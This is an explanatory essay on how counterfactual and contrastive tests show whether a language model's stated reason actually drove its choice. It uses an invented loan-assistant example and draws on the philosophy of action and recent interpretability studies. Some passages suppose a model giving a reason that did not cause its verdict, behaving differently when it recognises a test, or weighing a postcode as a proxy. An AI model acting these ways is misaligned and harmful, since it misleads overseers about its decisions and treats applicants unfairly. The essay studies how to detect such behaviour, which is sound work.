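# Testing which reasons moved an AI system: counterfactual dependence and reasons-responsiveness

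## Reasons and choices in language models

When an AI system gives a reason for a choice, that reason may or may not be what produced the choice. One way to find out is a counterfactual test, in which someone changes the consideration the system cited, keeps the rest of the case the same, and checks whether the choice changes. The idea comes from the philosophy of action and the theory of causation, where questions such as "would she have done it anyway?" help to separate the reasons that moved a person from other reasons she had. Researchers now run such tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results can mislead, because removing the reason that produced a choice can leave the choice unchanged, and removing something that was never a reason can change it.

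We will use one invented example throughout. A bank uses a language model as a loan assistant. A clerk gives it an applicant's file, and it returns a recommendation with a short explanation. One recommendation reads: "Decline, because of the two missed payments." The file does record two missed payments, but it also shows a high level of debt and the applicant's postcode. A lender may properly weigh missed payments and debt. Weighing the postcode is more troubling, because it can stand in for facts about a person that a lender should not consider.

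The stated reason might not be the true one, even if the applicant did miss the payments and missed payments are a good reason to decline a loan. The system could have based its decision entirely on the debt or the postcode.

### Three kinds of reason

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "reason", which covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three of them. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the action happened, whether or not the agent acted in its light. (A consideration is simply a fact or claim, such as "two missed payments", that an agent could take into account in choosing.)

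The encyclopedia's main illustration is Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. Since she has been faithful, there is no normative reason for the killing, even if one leaves aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, because that is what he considers when he deliberates. The fact that he *believes* she has been unfaithful explains the killing, but it is not his motivating reason, as he reasons about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs.

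The same split appears in the loan file. Suppose the bank's records are wrong and the applicant never missed a payment. Then missed payments give the bank no normative reason to decline, but "two missed payments" may still be the consideration that moved the assistant. The explanation of the output will include the mistaken line in the file, the assistant's training and the wording of the bank's instructions.

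Some reasons explain behavior without being anyone's reason for acting. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) gives the example of a man who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but he did not act on it, as he would if he saw his doctor about constantly oversleeping. A machine's behavior can have many such merely explanatory reasons. If a quirk of training made the word "decline" more likely after long files, a file's length would help explain a refusal in the same way that oversleeping explains the man's absence.

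An agent may also have a reason and not act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning, knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She might act on both reasons, or she might see both as reasons and act on only one. The second possibility is central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that motivating reasons are causes of action. If they were not, it would be hard to say what makes one of her two reasons, and not the other, the reason she acted on. She may also hoover despite giving some weight to the fact that the noise will disturb a second, considerate neighbour. That fact is a con-reason, a consideration that counted against the action but was outweighed.

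Like the hooverer, the loan assistant has two good reasons for what it does, since both the missed payments and the debt are grounds for declining. Its stated reason, the one it cites in its answer or written reasoning, is one of these. Whether the missed payments, the debt or both moved it is a separate question that depends on how it arrived at the word "decline".

### How a language model produces a choice

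A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how developers set those weights in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, they adjust them further using sample conversations and human rankings of answers, so that the network follows instructions and behaves acceptably. The bank's clerk uses the model after this training, when its weights are fixed.

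The clerk's prompt consists of the bank's instructions and the applicant's file. The model receives it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "payments" comes to include information about "two" and "missed". These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for each input, while its weights stay the same.

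The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the last layer's activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use the prompt "The cat sat on the", after which a model gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". In a step called sampling, the surrounding software picks one token, typically by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. When the loan assistant's verdict is due, the model gives one probability to "decline" and another to "approve", and the draw determines which word the clerk reads. The same file can therefore be declined on one run and approved on another.

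Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can affect that answer, but how much it does has to be tested. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the content and logical validity of this reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning.

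The order of the words matters too. In "Decline, because of the two missed payments", the model produces the verdict before the explanation, so the written explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The sentence itself is not evidence that the explanation is accurate, but the explanation may still be accurate, because the activations that the model computed from the file feed into both the verdict and the explanation.

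Suppose the bank's engineers run the assistant many times on four versions of the file, keeping the postcode and everything else the same, and count how often it recommends declining. The figures below are invented.

| What the file shows | Chance of "decline" (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debt | 95% |
| Missed payments only | 90% |
| High debt only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

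The top row is for the applicant's actual file. The 10% in the bottom row comes from whatever else in the file counts against the applicant. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the probability of "decline" at the final step varies from run to run with the content of that reasoning, so each figure in the table is the share of complete runs that end in a refusal.

### Whether a language model has reasons at all

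Asking for the assistant's motivating reason assumes that the assistant can act in light of a consideration, which philosophers dispute. There are reasons why robots behave as they do, but Sandis asks whether robots can also act on considerations they take to favour their actions. He thinks the question is important because, if machines are going to make weighty decisions for people, they should make them for reasons.

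The phrase "take to favour" matters because, on an influential view that Davidson shared, an agent who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example of Warren Quinn's, in which a person turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing good in doing so. He does not seem to act for a reason. A sceptic will say that the loan assistant is similar, because the phrase "two missed payments" raises the probability of "decline" without the assistant treating the missed payments as *counting in favour* of declining. Not everyone accepts this condition, since animals and young children seem to act for reasons without any concept of a good action or a good reason. A test that excludes them may be too strict for machines as well.

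Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the methods engineers use to explain the outputs of opaque models do not provide reason explanations. Philosophers have two main families of views about what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons. On causal and dispositional views, the explanation cites states of the agent that cause the action or dispose the agent to it. Graff finds it unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to the normative attitudes that go with motivating reasons. On interpretative views, the explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models do not meet this requirement. He recommends causal explanations instead of reason explanations, and warns that talk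 of a model's reasons may lead users to rely on the model too much.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. He argues that a language model's operation is fully characterised by probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, learned from data, and that whatever its words seem to be about is derived, not its own. His conclusion concerns moral responsibility, which belongs to the discussion of reasons-responsiveness, but the premise would also cast doubt on talk of motivating reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists the inability to act for reasons, rather than merely in accordance with them, among sceptics' standard grounds for denying that AI systems are moral agents.

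A complete description of a system at one level does not rule out a true description at another. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy: concluding, from the fact that developers pretrain a model to predict the next token, that the model does nothing else. The training objective does not describe everything that happens inside a model, so the trained model has to be examined directly. Experiments have found internal states that do more than the sceptic's view suggests.

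The clearest example comes from a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on this and related work to argue that language models represent the world in states that their outputs depend on.

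Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about belief, desire and intention, because slight changes to the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to crediting language models with a psychology. If rephrasing the bank's instructions turned refusals into approvals while the file stayed the same, it would be odd to say that the assistant held a settled view about missed payments. Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent whose beliefs and desires stay stable throughout that conversation, or a single steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour. They leave the matter open, and add that the long, multi-step plans of recent coding agents are hard to dismiss, even though users set those agents' goals and each session starts from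 scratch.

Other philosophers are more willing to speak of a system's reasons. Graff was answering a suggestion with recent defenders, including Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, who examined how to make explanations by reasons fit AI systems, using a case in which a system and its human overseer disagree. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, they argue directly that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons, starting from the premise that people use such systems because they work so well. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the bolder claim that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree, because they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want. That inference looks too quick, since a system might track other people's reasons very well without having any of its own.

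The survey by Millière and Buckner traces much of the disagreement over whether language models reason to different views of what reasoning requires. Some accounts require the reasoner to take its premises to justify its conclusion, and the case that language models do this is tenuous. Other accounts require only structured internal transitions that generalise beyond memorised cases. The evidence that language models meet this requirement is increasingly suggestive, though it is stronger for models trained on formal tasks than for models trained on ordinary text.

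### What the tests can show a doubter

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, bring the dispute closer to experiment. They use a distinction from John Rawls's description of the citizens of a just society, between acting *from* a principle and merely acting in accordance with it. On their reading, the difference lies in how conduct holds up when circumstances change. Citizens who comply only while it suits them will defect when it stops suiting them. We can test an AI system for this by running it through case after case, as we cannot do with a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that a system might recognise the test and behave differently under it. They also suggest that if we can tell when a system is *not* acting from a given reason, we can tell when it is. This is less secure than it sounds, since a consideration can affect an output without being the system's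 reason for it, as the length of the file did above.

Someone who doubts that last inference can still learn a good deal from the test. In the invented table, the chance of a refusal is 95% when the file shows both missed payments and debt, and 10% when it shows neither. So the recommendation was sensitive to the combination of those two considerations, whether or not the assistant saw them as reasons. This is a causal finding, of the kind that Graff recommends. Keshet should accept it too, because if a language model is a mapping from inputs to probabilities, changing the input and recording the probabilities is how one studies that mapping.

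The alteration justifies this conclusion. Millière and Buckner stress that an experimenter may be able to read information from a model's activations even if it plays no part in the output. Showing that it does play a part requires interfering with it. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. The postcode needs the same kind of test, because finding it somewhere in the assistant's activations would prove very little. It is in the file, so we would expect some trace of it. If changing the postcode shifts the chance of a refusal, the bank has a problem whether or not language models act for reasons.

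## Would the choice have changed?

A clerk who reads "Decline, because of the two missed payments" wants to know whether the missed payments were the reason for the verdict, not just whether they had some influence on it. Showing that an influence was the reason takes an argument, which starts with people who have more than one reason for what they do.

### Davidson's two reasons

Davidson argued that motivating reasons are causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that reasons are not causes, and that giving a man's reason redescribes his action so that it makes sense. One of them, A. I. Melden, used the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver is approaching the turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows that raising his arm is the way to do it.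 Davidson replied that all this could be true of a man who raised his arm for some other reason, such as waving to a friend. The driver's reason explains his action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason".

Davidson explained that "because" as causation. He took an agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The pair must show what the agent saw in favour of the action, and it must also cause the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now think of a reason as what the agent believed, as in Othello's case, but one can still ask whether "two missed payments", through whatever state of the model encodes it, produced the word "decline".

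Davidson also saw that agents can be wrong about which reason moved them. Suppose you want to save Charles pain and also want him out of the way, and you poison him. You may be mistaken about which motive made you do it, particularly when one pleases you and the other does not. Davidson thought such errors were rare because people normally know their own reasons without evidence, but a bank has no assurance that its loan assistant does.

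### Dependence as a sign of causation

Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* gives a simpler case. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. To find this out, a friend would naturally ask whether Amelie would have gone if Carol had been away. The question is about counterfactual dependence. Amelie's trip depends on Carol's being there if Amelie would not have gone otherwise.

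*Causation* (Lewis 1973) bases a theory of causation on counterfactual dependence. It starts from David Hume's remark that, where one thing causes another, the second would not have existed without the first. David Lewis determined what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A had been true, C would have been true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C, or when A is impossible. One event depends causally on another if it would have occurred had the other occurred, and would not have occurred had the other not occurred. When both events actually happened, only the second condition needs checking.

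The closest world without some event is usually one that matches ours until just before the event and then diverges. Lewis allowed a small violation of the laws of nature to make this possible, because otherwise removing one event would mean changing the whole past that led to it. This resembles an experiment that keeps the history fixed, removes one thing and observes what follows. Nobody can run that experiment on Amelie's trip, but the bank's engineers can run it on the loan assistant by changing one line of the file and running the assistant again.

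Lewis held that if one event depends on another, the other is a cause of it, but that an event can also have causes it does not depend on. On his theory, a cause need only start a chain in which each event depends on the one before. The last event might not depend on the first, since something else could have brought it about.

### From the test to the motive

When a counterfactual test removes a consideration altogether, we will call it a but-for test. Take an applicant whose file shows missed payments and little debt. In the invented table above, the assistant declines 90% of the time. The engineers take the missed payments out, and it declines 10% of the time. It seems natural to conclude that the assistant declined because of the missed payments. Written out, the argument has five steps:

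1. The engineers altered the consideration and nothing else.
2. The choice changed.
3. So the choice depended on the consideration.
4. So the consideration was a cause of the choice.
5. So the consideration was the assistant's motivating reason.

Badly made alterations undermine step 1. Deleting the line about missed payments also shortens the file, and may leave a gap that the model treats as a lost record. Proxies cause a similar problem. A postcode can stand in for other facts about a person, so changing it may change several considerations at once.

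The claim in step 2 that the choice changed depends on which alternatives count as different. If the assistant switches from "decline" to "refer to a manager", the applicant still has not got the loan. The switch counts as a change if the contrast was between declining and referring, but not if it was between declining and approving.

The move to step 3 can fail because the assistant's answer can vary by chance between runs on the same file, which makes a single changed answer poor evidence of dependence. It can also fail because of what philosophers call finks, things that change a disposition at the moment someone tests it. If a visibly doctored file made the assistant treat the case as an audit and apply stricter rules, its answer would show how it behaves in audits but would be little evidence of how it had handled the original.

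Step 4 is the safest of the five, since on Lewis's theory dependence between distinct events is enough for causation. The danger here is a common cause. The assistant wrote its verdict, "decline", before its explanation, "because of the two missed payments", and both came from the model's processing of the file. It would therefore be a mistake to say that without the explanation, the assistant would not have written "decline". Lewis discussed the same pattern, in which one cause has two effects and the earlier effect looks as if it produced the later one. He denied that the later effect depends on the earlier one, because if the earlier effect had been missing, the cause would still have been there and would still have produced the later effect. An engineer can follow the same rule by changing only the explanation and leaving the file and the verdict as they were.

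Step 5 raises most of the philosophical questions. Lewis analysed a "broad and nondiscriminatory" concept of causation, which covers every cause of an event and leaves aside how people pick out one as *the* cause. The refusal depends on the missed payments, but it depends just as much on the applicant's having asked for a loan, since there would otherwise have been nothing to refuse. Nobody would offer the application as the assistant's reason for declining. Davidson's requirement that a reason show something to be said for the action excludes it, because asking for a loan does not count in favour of being refused one. But Davidson warned that his two conditions together do not define acting for a reason. A consideration may favour an action and also cause it by a freakish route, known as a deviant causal chain, without being what the agent acted on.

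### Sufficient and necessary

People who use the but-for test often rely on two claims without separating them. The first is that dependence is sufficient, so if the choice depends on a consideration, that consideration was the reason. An engineer relies on this claim when she sees the choice change and concludes that she has found the reason. The second is that dependence is necessary, so if a consideration was the reason, the choice depends on it. She relies on this claim when the choice stays the same and she concludes that the stated reason was false.

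Either claim can fail while the other holds. In the file with missed payments and little debt, we may suppose that the missed payments were the reason for the refusal. Necessity then holds, because the refusal depends on them. Sufficiency fails, because the refusal also depends on the application, which was not a reason for it. We could repair sufficiency by adding conditions, for instance by counting only considerations that the assistant treats as favouring a refusal and that affect its decision in the normal way. These conditions would not help with necessity. If Amelie would have gone to see Steve even if Carol had been away, her trip does not depend on Carol, but Carol may still be the reason she went.

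One recent theory of acting for a reason uses counterfactual dependence to distinguish the reason an agent acted on from one she merely had. As Capraru reports it, Megan Fritts proposed in 2021 that meeting Carol is Amelie's reason for travelling partly because Amelie would not be travelling otherwise. Her trip does not depend on Steve in this way, which is meant to explain why Steve is not her reason. Capraru objects that an agent may have a backup reason that would produce the same action if the real one were missing.

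Fritts does not think that reasons explain actions by causing them. She goes from dependence to the reason without step 4, so one can use the but-for test and still reject Davidson's answer.

### The test on the loan file

The applicant's actual file also shows high debt, and the assistant declines it 95% of the time. When the engineers remove the missed payments and leave the debt, it declines 90% of the time. If they ran each version once, the assistant would decline both about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). In those cases, they would probably report that the missed payments made no difference, and might add that the assistant had misreported its reason.

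That conclusion holds only if a reason must be necessary to matter, and the rest of the table counts against it. Without the debt, the missed payments alone produce a refusal in most runs. Removing them from the applicant's file barely changes the refusal rate because the debt is also enough. Removing only the debt likewise lowers the rate from 95% to 90%. An engineer who removed one consideration at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both lowers the rate to 10%.

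The test arguably does detect something, a drop of five percentage points. With enough runs the engineers could measure that drop reliably, which would show that the chance of a refusal depends a little on the missed payments even here. But five points is a poor guide to the effect of the missed payments, since the same line accounts for eighty points in another file.

A null result does not confirm the assistant's explanation either. The four figures in the table are consistent with a system in which both considerations influenced the choice. They are also consistent with one in which only the missed payments did, but the debt would have led to the same choice without them, or the reverse. So the test is least informative in the case Davidson asked about, where an agent has two reasons, each sufficient, and may have acted on only one.

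Lewis's chains help with some of these cases. If the missed payments led to some intermediate state of the model, and the refusal depended on that state, then the missed payments were a cause of the refusal even though it would have happened without them. An engineer has to look inside the model to use this idea, because the file and the verdict are only the two ends of the chain. Lewis declined to rule on cases in which two factors have an equal claim to be causes, saying he had no firm opinions about them. Doubts about how the theory handled backups later led him to revise it fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

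### Whether reasons have to be causes

All this assumes that Davidson was right to look for a cause. Dickenson (2007), in *Reasons, Causes, and Contrasts*, points out that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson claims that causation best explains why an agent acted on one reason rather than another. Dickenson disagrees, because saying that Amelie's wish to see Carol caused her trip does not explain why her wish to see Steve did not. He argues that the best explanation would add that one reason was motivationally stronger than the other, and people who deny that reasons are causes can appeal to strength too. The dissertation *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004) goes further and holds that strength is best understood by interpreting the agent, without appealing to causes.

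Davidson presented the causal account as the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative", not as proven. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds such an alternative in Wittgenstein, and separates two questions that Davidson's challenge combines: how we tell which reason someone acted on, and what makes it the reason. Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. The student may secretly hate him, or may have been pointing at something. We would accept that the student was pointing if a church steeple was in view, he had never shown any ill feeling, and he was known to be truthful. On this view, the agent's reason is the one that weighed most in her deliberation, or the one that makes best sense of everything she says and does, and neither answer refers to a cause.

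Causalists have three replies. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Reasons and Causes*, a collection of essays on Davidson's paper, objects that a consideration may make an action look reasonable, but it is unclear how it explains the action unless it plays a causal role. Weakness of will is a difficulty for the idea that the weightiest reason wins. Someone may put off her work to watch television while judging that the reasons for working are better. Davidson could allow for this, because he came to hold that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. Capraru concedes that opponents have met Davidson's original challenge but sets them a new one, which is to explain why people's reasons predict their actions much better than chance. If reasons do not cause actions, this looks like an enormous coincidence. Capraru's reply seems the strongest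 of the three, though he presents it as shifting the burden of proof and not as a refutation.

Despite this disagreement, a follower of Wittgenstein and a follower of Davidson would have grounds to run the same experiment. On Wittgenstein's view, the agent's own account of its reasons normally has special authority, but here the bank wants to check the loan assistant's account, so it has to look at how the assistant behaves across comparable cases. The most controlled way to do that is to change one thing in a file at a time and run the file again. They would still disagree about step 5, since only Davidson's follower thinks that part of being the reason for a decision is being a cause of it.

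## Which alternative the choice is compared with

Anyone testing why a loan assistant declined an application has to decide, before running the experiment, what to compare the refusal with. A clerk who asks why the assistant declined may want to know why it did not approve the loan, or why it did not refer the file to a manager. These questions can have different answers for the same file.

A second invented applicant also has two missed payments and high debt. The bank now allows three recommendations (decline, refer to a manager, approve), and the software always picks the most probable one, so chance plays no part. With the full file, the assistant declines. When the engineers remove only the missed payments, it refers the case. When they remove only the debt, it approves.

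Here the missed payments explain why the assistant declined the application rather than referring it to a manager, because it would have referred an applicant who had only the debt. The debt explains why it declined the application rather than approving it, because it would have approved an applicant who had only the missed payments. So "because of the two missed payments" correctly answers the clerk's question about why the application wasn't referred, but not the question about why it wasn't approved.

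### Differences that explain

The philosopher Fred Dretske described this pattern in "Contrastive Statements" (1972). In one of his examples, Clyde, a confirmed bachelor, will inherit a fortune only if he marries by a certain age. He marries Bertha because she is an archaeologist who spends most of the year abroad and will hardly disturb his life. The inheritance was Clyde's reason for *marrying* Bertha but not for marrying *Bertha*, since any wife would have secured it. The stressed word determines whether the wedding is compared with staying single or with marrying someone else.

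Which cause explains an event also depends on the alternative the event is compared with. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton notes that a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India has a famine and other countries do not. Under his difference condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". In other words, we must find something that helped to cause P and had no "corresponding event" in the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith contracts paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he has paresis and Jones does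 not.

On Lewis's rival account, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. His invitation from Monash University explains why he once went there rather than to Oxford, but his wish to be near good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objected that the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition if Oxford had invited him too, although it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The difference condition avoids this problem because it would count the Oxford invitation as a matching event. It is easy to cite a shared cause by mistake when comparing loan files. If a declined file and a referred file both show missed payments, the missed payments can't explain why the assistant treated them differently, even if they helped to cause the refusal.

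Lipton also explained why it helps to name a contrast. The question of what would have been different earlier had the assistant not declined has no definite answer, because there are many ways of not declining. Naming "refer" narrows the question. It also lets us identify what to hold fixed, which is whatever refusal and referral have in common, here the debt. The engineers can therefore use the contrast to decide which line of the file to remove and which to keep. Lipton remarked that the ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, and that Jones is only a stand-in. The engineers don't need a stand-in because they can rerun the applicant's own file.

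Lipton did not define a "corresponding" event, so it is unclear whether an unpaid phone bill in one file corresponds to a missed loan payment in another. He also did not say what counts as the explanation when there are several differences at once.

Whether a consideration is a good reason for a choice can depend on the alternative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of a dinner for vegetarian guests. Their diet is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not a reason to make it rather than mushroom risotto. In *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, Snedegar holds that the word "reason" always expresses a relation to a set of alternatives, though he allows that this relation may rest on a simpler, non-contrastive kind of favouring.

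A lender might well think that missed payments are a good reason to decline an application rather than approve it, but a poor reason to decline it rather than refer it to a manager, who could ask the applicant what went wrong. For the second applicant, the missed payments made the difference between declining and referring, where they are the weaker justification. A clerk who checked only whether missed payments are a good reason to refuse credit would miss this weakness.

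### Unstated contrasts

People rarely say which alternative they have in mind when they ask why something happened. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that the money was there. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how listeners work out the intended contrast. About 50 people read 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window, and picked the alternative that someone asking "why?" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen contrasts best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could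 happen next.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. The model's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B and in 10 for GPT-5.2, but in only 6 and 5 for two much smaller models. They recommend stating the contrast explicitly when asking chatbots why-questions. The set of scenarios is small and newer models may do better, but the advice is easy to follow.

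The alternative matters for judging a stated reason. Suppose the clerk asks "Why did you decline?", meaning "rather than approve", but the assistant explains why it declined rather than referred, correctly citing the missed payments. If the engineers then remove the missed payments and look for an approval, they will not get one, and they may wrongly report that the explanation was false.

### "Because of this reason, not because of that one"

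The philosopher George Botterill used contrast to question the starting point of Davidson's argument, which is that someone can have two reasons and act on only one. Botterill grants that everyday psychology seems to allow this. People say "I did it because of R1, not because of R2", and they may be sincere. But he argues that once we see reason-giving as a kind of contrastive explanation, it becomes doubtful that such cases exist. He adds that even a sincere statement of this sort reports the speaker's conscious reasoning and has no special authority about the mechanism that motivated the action.

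For the second applicant, the statement "It declined because of the missed payments, not because of the debt" is true if declining is compared with referring and false if it is compared with approving. If no alternative is specified, the statement has no settled truth value. Some apparent cases of acting on one reason and not another will turn out to be like this, with each reason explaining the choice over a different alternative.

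Specifying the contrast does not resolve every case. For the first applicant, either consideration alone was usually enough for a refusal. If the contrast is "declined rather than approved", both considerations still favour the refusal, and it is still unclear whether one or both of them moved the assistant. The difference condition doesn't settle this, because a file with neither consideration differs from the actual one in two respects at once. This is one of the problems Lipton left open.

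A defender of Botterill could reply that in such a case both reasons explain the choice, and there is no further fact about which one moved the agent. That seems wrong for Amelie, who has reason to see both Carol and Steve in Chicago but goes only to see Carol. A finer contrast may show this, such as why she went in a week when only Carol was free rather than one when only Steve was. The loan assistant can make only three recommendations, so there are fewer finer contrasts to try, but it would be odd if its reasons depended on how many options the bank had given it. Botterill's point about authority seems stronger, and it applies with more force to the assistant than to a person, since the assistant wrote its verdict before its explanation.

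### Contrasts in yes/no tests

Many tests of language models record only whether the answer changed, without stating which alternative it is compared with. Suppose an engineer tests the assistant on the second applicant's file. If she records whether it declined, she sees a change when she removes either the debt or the missed payments, and concludes that both mattered. If she records whether it approved, she sees a change only when she removes the debt. If she records whether it referred the case, she sees a change only when she removes the missed payments. All three results are correct and come from the same runs.

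The remedy is to record all three recommendations separately and to report each result alongside the alternative used for comparison. An engineer who merges "refer" with "decline" because neither gives the applicant a loan loses the only evidence that the missed payments affected the recommendation.

### Comparing an answer with the runner-up

Researchers can also compare the answer with one named alternative, usually the model's second choice. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens, the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

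ln [P(decline) / P(refer)] = logit(decline) − logit(refer)

The other tokens' scores do not affect the difference. A difference of 1 means "decline" is about 2.7 times as likely as "refer". The invented scores below would produce the second applicant's results.

| What the file shows | "decline" | "refer" | "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debt | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| High debt only | 3 | 4 | 2 |
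| Missed payments only | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The missed payments lower the score for "refer", and the debt lowers the score for "approve". Removing the missed payments changes the difference between the scores for "decline" and "refer" from +1 to −1 but leaves the difference between "decline" and "approve" at +1. The score for "decline" never changes, so measuring that score alone would show no effect from either consideration. The probability of "decline" falls from 58% to 24% whichever consideration the engineers remove, so measuring only that probability would not distinguish between their effects.

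Contrastive methods for language models predate current systems. MiCE (2021) searched for the smallest edit to a text that would flip a classifier to a chosen label. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explained why a model preferred one next word to another. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues applied that idea to the mistakes of small open models on four standard benchmarks. They located the first wrong token in each answer and compared it with the highest-ranked alternative that would have put the answer back on a correct path. They then passed the difference between the two tokens' scores backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer until every word of the prompt had a share.

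In one case the prompt asked for an itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma where "and" would have followed the instruction. In the smallest model, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing the comma, while in a larger model it clearly did. So the method can show that a model neglected a consideration it should have used.

The need for a single contrasting token excludes most failures. Tan and colleagues obtained usable pairs for between 17% and 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. On two benchmarks, they excluded about two thirds of the cases they examined because they could find no suitable contrast. They also tried three other contrasts for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.51 of the ten words that contributed most stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring for people debugging a model, but the second applicant's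 file shows how much the answer can change when the alternatives differ in kind.

Dividing up a score doesn't test the effect of changing the input, so Tan and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked words in 60 cases. Masking an average of 1.7 words changed the model's wrong token in every case. However, they counted any new token as a success, so the check supports an explanation of why the model chose this token rather than something else, but gives weaker support for why it chose this token over the particular alternative they had named.

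*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends the idea to models that turn speech into text. One example is a system that translates the English word "curious" as the feminine *curiosa*. An ordinary explanation picks out whatever in the recording helped to produce the word, while a contrastive one picks out what favoured the feminine form over the masculine, which is what someone worried about gender bias wants to see. *Why this and not that?* (2025) gives the question a logical form. An answer to "Why P, but not Q?" is the smallest set of three statements: one that the two cases share, one that combines with it to yield P without Q, and one that replaces the second to yield Q without P. For the second applicant, with referral as the contrast, these are the high debt, the missed payments, and the absence of missed payments.

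### When the model names the contrast

A model's explanation of its choice sometimes includes which alternative it rejected and what that alternative lacked. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such explanations by supplying the missing fact. The models chose answers to questions from four or six candidates with short profiles. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's stated reason for ruling out the film *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a death date, taken from another film's profile, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original answer.

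In 25 of the 387 cases in the main four-candidate run, only the relevant sentence drew the model to the rival it had named, and in 7 only the irrelevant sentence did. A second group of models did not clearly show this effect. The strongest result came from a different comparison, in the six-candidate run, where the same irrelevant sentence attracted the model more often in the named rival's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned (36 cases against 9). The model may switch to its runner-up after almost any change, and an experimenter who watches only the runner-up could mistake that for sensitivity to a reason. Rastogi concludes that we still do not know whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

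### Replies with no list of options

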